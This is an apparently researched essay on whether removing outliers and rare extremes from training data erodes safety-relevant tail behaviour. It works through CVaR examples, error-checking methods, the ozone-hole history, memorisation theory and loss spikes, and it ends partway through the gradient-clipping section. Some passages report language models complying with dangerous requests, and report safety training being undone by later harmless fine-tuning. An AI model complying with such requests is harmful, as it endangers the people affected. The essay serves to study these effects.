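# Does Filtering Rare Extremes from Training Data Erase the Tail Behaviour That Safety Depends On?

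## Outliers, near misses and what safety needs from them

People usually clean the data used to train machine-learning systems, and a common step is to delete outliers, the records that are far from all the others. This is often sensible, because a reading of 900 degrees in a weather log almost certainly came from a broken sensor, and a model trained on it would learn something false. But crashes in driving logs and violent hurricanes in weather archives are outliers too. If the cleaning also removes these, the model may not encounter one until people depend on it.

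Whether that makes a system less safe depends on what "safe" means, because a single deletion can improve one kind of safety while damaging another.

### The terms

NIST, the US standards institute, defines an outlier in *What are outliers in the data?* as an observation at an abnormal distance from the other values in a random sample. It adds that this more or less leaves the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal. The term therefore describes a value's distance from the others without implying a cause. An analyst following ASTM's industrial standard, *Standard Practice for Dealing With Outlying Observations*, should keep an outlier that is merely an extreme case of the data's ordinary randomness. The analyst therefore has to separate errors from real events first, which can be hard.

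A rare extreme is a real event that is both uncommon and severe. A harmless one-second power cut doesn't qualify, even if it is uncommon, and neither do heart attacks in a big emergency ward, where staff see them every day.

A near miss is an event that came close to causing serious harm but didn't. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from robotics. While a robot collects data, its operators stop it whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The last entry in the log records zero cost because the robot has touched nothing, but its inertia would have carried it into the obstacle if the operators hadn't stepped in. That entry is an infeasible state, meaning that the robot is safe now but has no available action that avoids a later violation. Anyone who cleans data by looking for large numbers can easily overlook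 near misses, because the numbers recorded for them are often small.

The tails of a range of outcomes are the rare, extreme cases at either end, the best and the worst. The bad tail is the one that matters for safety. Tail risk is the probability and severity of the worst outcomes.

### Putting a number on the tail

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a common measure of tail risk. It is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 1%. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) developed a way to calculate and minimise CVaR for investment portfolios, and noted that the method also works outside finance. CVaR builds on an older measure, value at risk (VaR). The 99% VaR is the lowest amount that losses stay within 99% of the time, and the corresponding CVaR is the average loss beyond that amount.

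For example, suppose a robot completes 10,000 episodes of a delivery task. In 9,990 of them the penalty is 1, for wear and battery use. In the other 10 the robot hits someone and the penalty is 1,000. The total is 9,990 + 10,000 = 19,990, so the mean is 1.999. The median, or middle value, is 1. The CVaR of the worst 1% is the average over the 100 episodes with the highest penalties. Ten of these have a penalty of 1,000 and the other ninety have a penalty of 1, so the total is 10,090 and the average is 100.9.

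Those ninety ordinary runs may look like a mistake. The 99% VaR here is 1, because 99.9% of the runs cost no more than that. Someone who then averages only the losses above 1 gets 1,000, and someone who averages the losses at or above 1 gets 1.999, the mean of everything. Neither is the average of the worst 1%. The trouble is that the costs jump from 1 to 1,000 with nothing in between. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed in 1999 that no such jumps occur and put off the complication. They took it up in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), which matters for anyone who works from a finite sample of cases. Their earlier formula for samples gives the right figure here all the same. For q episodes and a level β, choose the threshold α that makes this expression as small as possible:

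α + [1 / (q(1 − β))] × (the sum, over all episodes, of any cost in excess of α)

With q = 10,000 and β = 0.99, the best α is 1. Ten episodes exceed it by 999 each, so the result is 1 + 9,990/100 = 100.9.

Now delete the top 0.1% of episodes by cost. Those are exactly the ten collisions. Every run left in the file costs 1, so the mean falls from about 2 to 1 and the CVaR falls from 100.9 to 1. The median was 1 before and is 1 after, and so is the 99% VaR. An engineer who watches the median sees nothing happen at all. If the team cleans its test data by the same rule, the test will also give a CVaR of 1, and meanwhile the robot still hits someone about once in a thousand runs. (If the ten large costs were typing errors, of course, the same arithmetic would be a correction.)

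Deleting records by a rule or by a classifier's score is called filtering, and there are milder treatments. Clipping keeps the record and caps its value, its reward or its effect on an update, an update being one small adjustment of the model during training. Engineers often clip because extreme values can make training unstable. Reweighting deletes nothing and makes some records count for more or less than others. The ten collisions look like this under each:

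| Treatment of the ten collisions | Mean | CVaR, worst 1% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.999 | 100.9 | 1 |
| Filtering: delete them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipping: cap their cost at 100 | 1.099 | 10.9 | 1 |
| Reweighting: count each one ten times | 10.9 | about 991 | 1 |

The top row describes the robot, and the other rows describe the data the model would learn from. A model trained on clipped data can still learn that collisions are bad, but it will estimate them to be a hundred times as bad as a normal run when they are a thousand times as bad. Reweighting deliberately exaggerates how often collisions happen.

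### Learning from a log, learning from text

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns how to act from rewards and penalties. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline version as learning only from data that has already been collected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is attractive where trial and error would be dangerous or unethical, but warns that safety then depends on what the dataset covers. The algorithm cannot fill gaps in the dataset by trying an action to see what happens.

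The log consists of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states, actions and results. Many algorithms use these to train a critic, a model that estimates how good or dangerous an action will be. CPQ, one of the methods surveyed in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a cost critic to screen actions while it improves the policy, the rule the system uses to choose actions. If the log contains no examples of dangerous outcomes, a cost critic has little basis for rating any action as dangerous.

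Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, uses a large amount of text, and post-training covers the later stages that shape the model's behaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety work at both. The developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text. In post-training, they trained a second copy of the pretrained model on data about the principles it should follow, then merged what it had learned with the abilities of a more general model.

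### Three meanings of "tail behaviour"

People who say filtering has spoiled a model's tail behaviour might mean what the model knows, how it acts, or how much harm it does. These need separate names because each requires a different test.

Knowledge here means the information a model has learned about rare events and the predictions it makes about them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained a weather model after removing tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest classes, from its archive. It forecast global weather about as well as a version trained on the full archive, but it predicted that Category 5 storms would be much weaker than they were and gave no signal that these forecasts were wrong. This result concerns a gap in one training set and doesn't show that AI forecasting fails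 on extremes in general. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a newer model called FGN beat IFS-ENS, a leading physics-based forecasting system, on the tracks of about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025.

Action is what the model does when the rare event occurs. A driving system might recognise black ice and still brake too hard. For a language model, the rare event may be a request for help with something dangerous. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how often small models (1.7 billion parameters) complied with such requests after safety post-training and a further round of harmless training on mathematics problems. Models pretrained on ordinary web text complied 38.8% of the time. Models pretrained only on the text that the researchers' classifiers rated safest complied more often, at 43.8%. The researchers suggest that a model which has never seen unsafe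 patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That seems plausible, but they also warn that training only on safe text reduces the model's factual coverage, so the lack of unsafe examples may not fully explain the increase.

Harm is how often the model itself causes damage, measured, for example, by collisions per thousand runs or the share of its output that is abusive. Filtering has a good record of reducing it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that removing toxic documents from a large collection of web text made the resulting models' output less toxic, and that stronger filters tended to lower the toxicity further.

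Action and harm overlap somewhat, since a model that complies with a dangerous request has both mishandled a rare situation and done harm. It still makes sense to test them separately, because a model can be harmless on a million ordinary questions and fail under the first determined attack. The CVaR of the delivery robot's costs measures harm, and a low value could mean either that the robot can recognise danger or that it has not encountered any.

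In the experiments of *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), the models with the most heavily filtered pretraining text generated the least toxic language but were also the worst at identifying it. Models trained with an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents, identified toxic language best on every dataset tried. It seems, then, that a company that wants a model to write children's stories should filter the same text in the opposite way from a company that wants one to moderate a forum. Together with the result of Maini and colleagues, this suggests that a filter that reduces harm can damage how a model acts as well as what it knows. But the two groups used different filters and different models, so combining their findings is an inference.

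Some evidence from inside the models suggests that they can become less dangerous without losing their understanding of danger. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies a very small set of parameters that models rely on to produce harmful answers. With those parameters set to zero, the models complied with harmful requests much less often but could still recognise such requests and explain their risks. The experiments edited finished models, not their training data, so the results cannot be used to predict what a filter will do.

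### The case for removal and the case against

Developers have reasonable grounds for removing extreme data. Models imitate their training data, so a language model trained on some vicious text will produce some vicious text. Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem in its simplest method, behaviour cloning, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as training a policy to predict the recorded action for each state. If the log contains crashes, the policy learns to copy the driving that led to them. Xue and colleagues found that their method's safety costs rose moderately as they gave it more unsafe data, and they think this is probably because it partly imitates that data. Correcting the model afterwards is also unreliable. In tests by Maini and colleagues, safety post-training brought compliance with harmful requests close to zero, but a little further training on harmless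 data then nearly quadrupled it in models with ordinary pretraining. Some records also contain very little worth learning. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, includes an advertisement for cannabis sweets that the filters failed to flag. A model trained on such advertisements may repeat the brand names to someone who asks about drugs. Other records are plain errors, from which a model learns nothing true.

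But a model can hardly learn where a boundary lies from examples on only one side of it. Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from simulated robot tasks and found that algorithms that cope well with plenty of unsafe samples then broke the safety limits badly, because they could not tell safe states from infeasible ones. Post-training weakens even the argument from imitation. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), including more toxic text in pretraining made the base model more toxic, but made it less toxic after the researchers had steered it away from toxicity. The suggested reason is that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer. Filters can also remove information that people need. One annotator in the audit of pretraining filters wanted to keep a sentence of practical health advice because removing it would hurt people with the condition.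 Deleting unsafe data also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) uses experiments in an artificial medical world, where some users ask for treatment and others ask how to cause harm, to argue that a model can learn unsafe behaviour by generalising from entirely safe data.

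## Telling errors from real rare events before deleting

Usually nobody knows at first which records are wrong, though both sides of that argument assume that someone does. A wind speed of 90 metres a second in a weather file looks the same whether it came from a hurricane or a loose wire.

It is reasonable to start by suspecting that extreme values are errors. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used software to extract crystal properties from scientific papers into a database, and tested their cleaning methods on a benchmark with known true values. Before cleaning, 89% of the twenty largest values were errors.

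### Five checks, cheapest first

The first step is to check the record's origin, including which sensor or document it came from, its units, and what else was happening at the time. This takes a few minutes per record if the pipeline stored the information, and may be impossible if it didn't. Manoj and colleagues keep the page, table cell and original snippet for every value. An early audit of their trusted records found a temperature that the software had taken from the unit of an electric field, an error that is obvious to anyone who checks the source. But checking the source won't reveal a number that the original paper got wrong. It can also make a real event look like an error, because a disaster may break the instruments that measure it, and the log will then show a faulty sensor.

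The next check is whether the value is physically possible. No battery material can store more charge than Faraday's law allows, and no capsule can release more than 100% of its drug. An expert needs time to write such rules, but they take almost no computing time to run. Of 112 values that the crystal team's software had accepted from three papers, 30 were defective, and simple checks, mostly rules about crystal symmetry, caught 21 of them. Limits like these miss any error that stays within the possible range, such as 61 typed for 16. The bigger danger for rare events is that someone sets the limit at the most extreme value on record, as if nothing beyond it were physically possible.

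A second instrument or an independent report can often show whether an extreme record is an error or a real event, but the most extreme records often have neither. Manoj and colleagues point out that when a material performs unusually well, often only one paper reports it. Even when several papers agree, the later ones may repeat an error from an earlier one.

One unusual reading could have many causes, but two hundred from the same place in the same month probably share one. That cause may be a real event or a broken sensor, so a cluster is only a reason to investigate. To find clusters, a team has to keep its rejected records and sort them by time, place and type. The sorting can go wrong, as Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) found in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, using photographs from construction sites, where robots have to notice workers who are kneeling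 or bending. Their software detects people, estimates where their joints are, and discards people whose joints it can't locate confidently. Kneeling and bending workers made up only about 2% of the people it kept. When the team sorted the rejected people by posture, a larger share appeared to be kneeling or bending, but the sorting relied on the same uncertain joint estimates. After they added similar noise to good records, the sorting put a similar share of those in the same group. They then tried four other clues to posture, such as the shape of the box around each person. By these measures, the filter kept kneeling and bending workers at between 0.26 and 0.66 times the rate for everyone else. Nobody has checked the clues by hand on the rejected images, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though all four suggest that the filter removes these workers more often than others.

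Human review comes last because it is the most expensive check, and it may not settle whether an example is an error. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* that even experienced dermatologists may disagree about a skin lesion until a laboratory has examined the tissue. Reviewers also see only the examples that earlier checks flag, so they miss errors that look ordinary.

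Manoj and colleagues combined similar checks, with a model-based audit in place of the search for clusters, and caught 81% of the errors in their benchmark. However, about 15% of the values they flagged were correct. They record every deletion. In their latest run, the software proposed 816 values, accepted 414, held 215 for review and rejected 187, with a reason for each. Their rule that a missing value is better than a wrong one suits people searching for the best material, since one false record-breaker can waste months of laboratory work, but it is much less suitable for a team short of crash data.

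### The ozone readings of 1983

The Antarctic ozone hole is the best-known case of real extremes that looked like errors, but the usual version of the story is partly wrong. In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen steeply. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole continent since 1978. According to *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a Lawrence Hall of Science course text, NASA's scientists had programmed their computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and so missed the low values.

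The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim asked NASA whether this was true and printed the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). Richard McPeters, the head of the ozone team, wrote that the software never threw data away. It flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units (a measure of the total ozone overhead) as possibly wrong, because before 1983 nobody had reliably measured so little. In mid-1984, when the team processed the data for October 1983, the number of flags jumped. The team compared the readings with data from the only ground station they had, at the South Pole, which reported a normal 300 units. But the station's figure was wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

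Bhartia and McPeters (2018) add in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the next season's South Pole readings arrived in October 1984 and confirmed the satellite's. The satellite team submitted a conference abstract about the low values that December, five months before Farman's paper appeared. Readings from Halley Bay could have confirmed the low values sooner. Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites showed the same thing, but his letter went to a centre that didn't manage the satellite instruments.

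McPeters and Bhartia were defending their own team, but Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, largely accepts their account and blames poor communication more than over-confidence in algorithms. A reader's comment below his article quotes an interview in which Farman says that NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking at it. But he agrees that NASA knew before his paper came out and hadn't deleted the readings. The popular version is right that the software couldn't handle such low values. It relied on 21 standard ozone profiles with totals between 200 and 650 units, and Bhartia and McPeters themselves describe a "large rejection of data".

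So the limit of 180 units did fairly little damage, because the flagged readings stayed in the archive and someone noticed how many there were. Most of the delay came from trusting a bad second source. An earlier clue seems to have led nowhere. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) recalls that in the winter of 1978 he mapped where the ozone software had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971. Implausibly low readings were one type of failure, and the failures were concentrated over Antarctica. The senior scientists discussed the pattern for most of an hour without resolving it. Kleespies considers it an early sign of the hole, but Bhartia and McPeters say it was unclear at the time whether such low readings were real.

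### Why automatic scores confuse the two

NASA's team had one suspicious region to investigate. With a million scattered records, people usually let a program score them.

Distance from the mean is the simplest score. Others come from watching a model train. A record's loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the recorded answer, and its forgetting score counts how often the model gets the record right and then gets it wrong again. All of these measure how badly a record fits the rest of the data. A mislabelled record fits badly because its label is wrong, and a rare valid record fits badly because the file contains few others like it. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) warns that single scores of this kind may rate both as equally uncertain. (Classifiers that score web text for quality, and anomaly detectors trained on data that already contain anomalies, face versions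 of the same problem.)

Li and colleagues illustrate this with two images of ordinary moles, one falsely labelled as melanoma and the other labelled correctly but hard to classify. The model's uncertainty about them followed almost the same curve throughout training. The researchers therefore also track whether the model's prediction matches the label, which it usually does eventually for a hard but correctly labelled image and usually doesn't for a mislabelled one. Their method beat ten others, but with 10% of the labels wrong, it still scored only 45% to 73% on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right.

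People disagree about which end of the ranking to delete. Those who prune data to save computing often keep the highest-scoring records because they seem the most informative, while those who clean labels delete them as probable mistakes. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, tried both orders on small datasets, ranking records by forgetting and by an early-training error score called EL2N. With clean labels, they could drop the lowest-scoring 40% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with almost no loss of accuracy. When they scrambled 30% of the labels, the same procedure wrecked the model because it deleted the false labels last, and deleting from the top worked far better. A high score can therefore indicate a valuable record when the labels are clean and a wrong one when many are false, and someone who doesn't know how many are false can't tell which.

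Deleting examples that are scored as likely errors may not even improve average performance. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested this on 870,514 apps. Deleting the 7,598 apps that three detectors all flagged lowered the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, by 0.0003 from about 0.79. Deleting 264,694 suspect apps lowered it by 0.0232. The test labels also contained errors, so the experiment may understate the benefit of cleaning.

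### When a record is the only one of its kind

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that a better score will solve this. It treats a dataset as a mixture of a few common groups and many rare ones, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A model may do badly on a group until it has trained on at least one member. In a sample of n records, some groups will appear exactly once. If such a group's true frequency is around 1 in n, it will probably come up again in use, so learning from the single example helps. If the group is far rarer, learning it is practically useless. One example isn't enough to tell which is the case. An algorithm that does not memorise lone records therefore avoids some junk but also fails on groups that do recur.

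Memorising has a precise meaning here: a model trained with the record gets it right, and a model trained without it probably wouldn't. In the simplest version of the theory, where all labels are correct,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of lone records the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of a group, given that the sample contains exactly one member of it. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 records drawn from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common group is 1/k as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the records are the only one from their group, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. An algorithm that doesn't fit these records has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible algorithm, which errs about 15% of the time if there are ten classes.

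A model does best to memorise the label on a lone record as long as that label is more likely to be right than any alternative, even though some such labels are false. In a crowded group, memorising a false label can do harm, but the error can be detected from its neighbours. This suggests treating a record that contradicts hundreds of close neighbours as a probable error, and using evidence from outside the dataset to judge a record that has no neighbours.

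It is less clear how far the theory applies to ordinary data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) raises this doubt and adds that memorising may hurt when many labels are wrong. Feldman also counts every mistake equally. By that measure, an event much rarer than 1 in n isn't worth memorising, which is fine for an unusual bird but not for a collision that does a thousand times as much damage as a normal run.

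Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by removing memorised images from real datasets. To find these images, they trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a smaller one with 100 classes, giving each model a random 70% of the images. If 90% of the models trained with an image labelled it correctly, and 30% of the models trained without it did, its memorisation score was 0.6. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but the memorised images included mislabelled and unrecognisable ones, so one might have expected their removal to improve accuracy.

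In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that noticeably raised accuracy on a particular test image. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those test images depended on a single training image. When they retrained without the training images in these pairs, at most about 2% of the training set, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, but accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. The second drop is partly due to selection, since the researchers had picked test images that depended on what they removed. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these were similar-looking images from different sources.

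*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of features. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a privacy filter that targets records prone to memorisation. On a set of coloured digits, the filter removed examples in each class's minority colour more often than the rest, and this reduced the model's accuracy on those colours.

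### Pruning and the worst-served classes

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that a minority class might disappear from a filtered dataset. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe had already seen this happen in *DRoP* (2024) when they tested Dynamic Uncertainty, a pruning score that measures how much a model's confidence in the right answer varies during training. On CIFAR-100, it gave arguably the best average accuracy of the methods they compared. But it removed entire classes when they kept only 10% of the images, and it tended to remove the most images from the classes where the model was already least accurate.

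Deleting records from an easier class can also help the weakest class. Vysogorets and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common classes spread along a line. Class A centres on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and class B centres on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The dividing point that minimises average error misclassifies 4.8% of A and 12.1% of B. Deleting half of A at random moves the best dividing point for the remaining data towards A, and both classes then have an error of 9.1%. The average error rises slightly, from about 8.5% to 9.1%, but B's error falls by three points. Their method, DRoP, applies this to real images by setting each class's quota according to its error rate and then deleting at random within the class.

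*RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) chooses a new subset for each pass through the data, so it never permanently discards a record. The number of records from each class is proportional to √(pE), where p is the class's share of the data and E its total loss. Within a class, it favours records with high losses, but it caps each loss at the highest that any record in the class had before training, on the assumption that anything higher may be a labelling error. Using 10% of the data at a time, it beat training on everything by more than 1% on imbalanced datasets.

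These results are good evidence against keeping every record out of caution. But quotas are set per class, and rare extremes seldom have their own label. In a driving log, near misses are grouped with ordinary braking, so a quota for "braking" doesn't protect them.

A score that picks out unusual records can still be useful if the flagged records aren't deleted. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) applies one to Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which land birds on water and water birds on land are the rare cases. The score flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 rare ones. Deleting the flagged images would have removed 70% of the rare cases. The researchers instead gave the flagged images more weight in training, so the only effect of flagging a common image by mistake is that it has too much influence.

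### A million records

Suppose a file of a million records contains 1,000 errors and 100 real extremes. A filter flags 90% of the errors, 90% of the extremes and 0.1% of the remaining records, and the team deletes every flagged record.

| | In the file | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Real extremes | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Ordinary records | 998,900 | 999 | 997,901 |
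| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,989 | 998,011 |

This filter deletes 90% of the extremes along with 90% of the errors, so errors still outnumber extremes ten to one in the remaining data. By the usual standards it is a good filter, because it removes most of the errors and deletes only 0.2% of the data. Inspecting a sample of the deletions could easily miss the problem. Extremes make up only about 4.5% of the deleted records (90 of 1,989), so an engineer who inspects 20 of them at random has roughly a 40% chance of finding no extremes.

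Reviewing all one million records at two minutes each would take over 33,000 hours, while reviewing only the 1,989 flagged records would take about 66. If the reviewer recognises 80% of the 90 real extremes among the flagged records, 72 go back into the file. Together with the 10 that were never flagged, 82 of the original 100 survive.

A team that can't do even that can test the filter on extremes it has already verified, such as crashes with an incident report. If the filter flags 18 of 20 of those, it is probably removing most of the unverified real events too.

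## Keeping training stable without deleting extremes

Engineers may want to delete some extreme records even after confirming that they are real, because a few very large values can stop a model from learning much else.

### How one record takes over

A model that predicts numbers usually learns by reducing squared loss, the square of the difference between its prediction and the recorded value. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 runs, and the recorded value is 1 for 99 of them and 1,000 for the other, a collision. If the model must predict one value for all 100 runs, squared loss is lowest at the mean, 10.99. That prediction is about 10 too high for the 99 runs and 989 too low for the collision, which still accounts for 99% of the loss. If the 1,000 was a typo for 1, it has made the estimate about 11 times the correct value.

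Real collisions also make the estimated average depend heavily on luck. If they happen in 1% of runs, the correct average is 10.99. But about 37% of samples of 100 runs contain no collision, which gives an estimate of 1, and about 18% contain two, which gives 20.98.

This luck affects neural networks throughout training because they learn from one small random sample, or batch, at a time. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method, calculates the gradient for each batch, meaning how the loss would change with each parameter, and moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. An extreme record can produce a gradient so large that the resulting step undoes earlier progress.

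Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, measured how far the gradients of single batches strayed from the average gradient. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the distances stayed close together. For BERT, an early language model, some were far larger than the rest, and the estimated variance had still not settled as the sample approached ten million. They call such noise heavy-tailed, which in their definition allows the variance to be infinite. A very simple loss, x²/2, shows why this matters. Its gradient is x, so with noise ξ and step size η, one step of SGD gives

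new x = x − η(x + ξ) = (1 − η)x − ηξ

The expected value of the new x² is at least η² times the expected value of ξ². If ξ has infinite variance, the expected squared gradient is also infinite after every step, and no fixed step size, however small, prevents this. Real gradients may well have finite variance, but it can be too large for that to help.

The damage can be severe in reinforcement learning. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that IMPALA, a standard learning agent, had a median score of about 60% of a human player's across 57 Atari games when rewards were capped. With the games' real rewards, which differ enormously in size between games, its median score was close to 0%.

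### Loss spikes and the data behind them

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss during training. Some last a few steps and do little harm, while others ruin a run that has already used a lot of computing. Google's team saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter language model of 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team recovered from a spike by returning to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps earlier and skipping the batch that had triggered the spike.

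The PaLM team also replayed the same batches from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not come back, which weakens the case for deleting troublesome data. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, take this to mean that problematic examples alone can't explain the spikes. The state of the model when it trained on the batch must have mattered too.

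Data can contribute to training spikes. The developers of OLMo 2, an open language model, found many long stretches of repeated text in the batches where spikes occurred. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how they removed documents in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) repeated 32 or more times, and set the training software to ignore any such repetition that remained. Spikes in the gradient became less frequent but didn't stop. The same repeated text could cause a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or in one ordering of the data but not another. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to similar junk, such as a single token repeated across the whole input. The model's developers then filtered out any sample with fewer than 82 different tokens out of 8,192.

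Other spikes need no unusual data at all. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, produced them on a quadratic with one parameter, ½θ², using Adam, the most common alternative to plain SGD. Adam divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of past squared gradients:

new v = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

As training goes well, the gradient g shrinks and so does v, so the effective step size, η/√v, grows. In this experiment the loss fell steadily until the effective step size reached about 38, then shot up. This matches the theoretical limit for Adam's stability on this curve, 2(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) = 38, where β₁ = 0.9 is the weight Adam uses to average past gradients. Because v has a long memory, it rises too slowly to shorten the steps in time. Lowering β₂ shortens the memory and reduces the spikes. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration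 in Chemical Space* (2025) also reports success with a low β₂, together with a change to the model's architecture, in training the chemistry model MIST. Its developers had looked for bad data but couldn't trace the spikes to any particular example.

Chen and colleagues tested deletion directly by provoking loss spikes in small language models with a raised learning rate. Skipping every batch with an unusually high loss and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the spikes. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well. The worst prediction in one spike came from an ordinary sentence about a war commemoration, where the model had to complete the word "Commandery". Its loss was 610, and replacing the token just before the missing ending with a comma cut the loss to 12.7. The sentence contained nothing that a filter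 for extreme content would target. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to spikes in larger models at normal learning rates.

Evidence from larger runs supports the same conclusion, though. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, reports that returning to a checkpoint didn't stop spikes from recurring. It links the spikes to extreme values inside the model's expert layers, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks. Training became more stable when the developers limited those values to at most 10. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes treating a spike with the same symptom by penalising large expert outputs.

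*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually full record of a 375-billion-parameter model's training run, in which the engineers went back beyond the latest checkpoint 40 times. At one point they repeatedly restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there. When they restarted from step 196,000 instead, the run passed step 199,538 without a spike, although new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. So the data at that step wasn't enough on its own to cause a spike. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists several possible mechanisms and treats the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem.

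It therefore makes sense to remove meaningless repetition. The developers of these runs never traced a spike to a record of a rare, severe event, so spikes are a poor reason for deleting such records. Spikes may also do no lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026) reports spikes in training a biology model, possibly caused by batches with large gradients, but the loss recovered without intervention and tests before and after the spikes showed no meaningful damage.

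A team can also skip an update without losing the data. When a spike occurs, the developers of the Ling models cancel the update and put the same data back into later batches at random (*Every FLOP Counts*, 2025). If the spike persists, they lower the learning rate for that step. This fits the evidence from PaLM that a batch that causes a spike at one point in training may be harmless later.

Safeguards that permanently ignore some text need more care. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted its own documents into OLMo 2's training data, and the rule against repetition masked at least part of 18 of them. Two of the 18 appeared only once in the data and were masked completely, so the model learned nothing from them even though they stayed in the dataset.

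### What each remedy does to a rare disaster

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions. The risky one gives a reward of +1 with 99% probability and −1,000 with 1% probability, so its mean reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01. The safe one always gives 0.5. A learner that repeats the choice many times should take the safe action, but several standard ways of stabilising training make it prefer the risky one.

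The oldest remedy is the trimmed mean. It sorts n values, drops the k lowest and the k highest, and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2k)

A few typing errors can't move a trimmed mean far, however large they are, but trimming also removes real extremes. Trimming 1% from each end of a long record of the risky action leaves only the +1s, so the action scores 1. The extreme values stay in the file, but they affect the score no more than if the team had deleted them.

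The Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, keeps every record and limits how hard each one can pull on the estimate. For an error r and a chosen limit δ, it is

r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

Huber loss treats small errors as squared loss does, but beyond δ it grows linearly, so the size of its gradient stays at δ. The best estimate m for the risky action balances the gradients from the two outcomes, so 0.99(1 − m) = 0.01δ. With δ = 1, m is about 0.99. This estimate still reflects the 1% chance of a bad outcome, but losing 1,000 affects it no more than losing 10. The estimate falls below 0.5 only if δ is more than 49.5.

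Gradient clipping applies a similar limit to the update itself. If the gradient g is longer than a threshold τ, the computer shortens it to length τ:

clipped g = g × min(1, τ/‖g‖)

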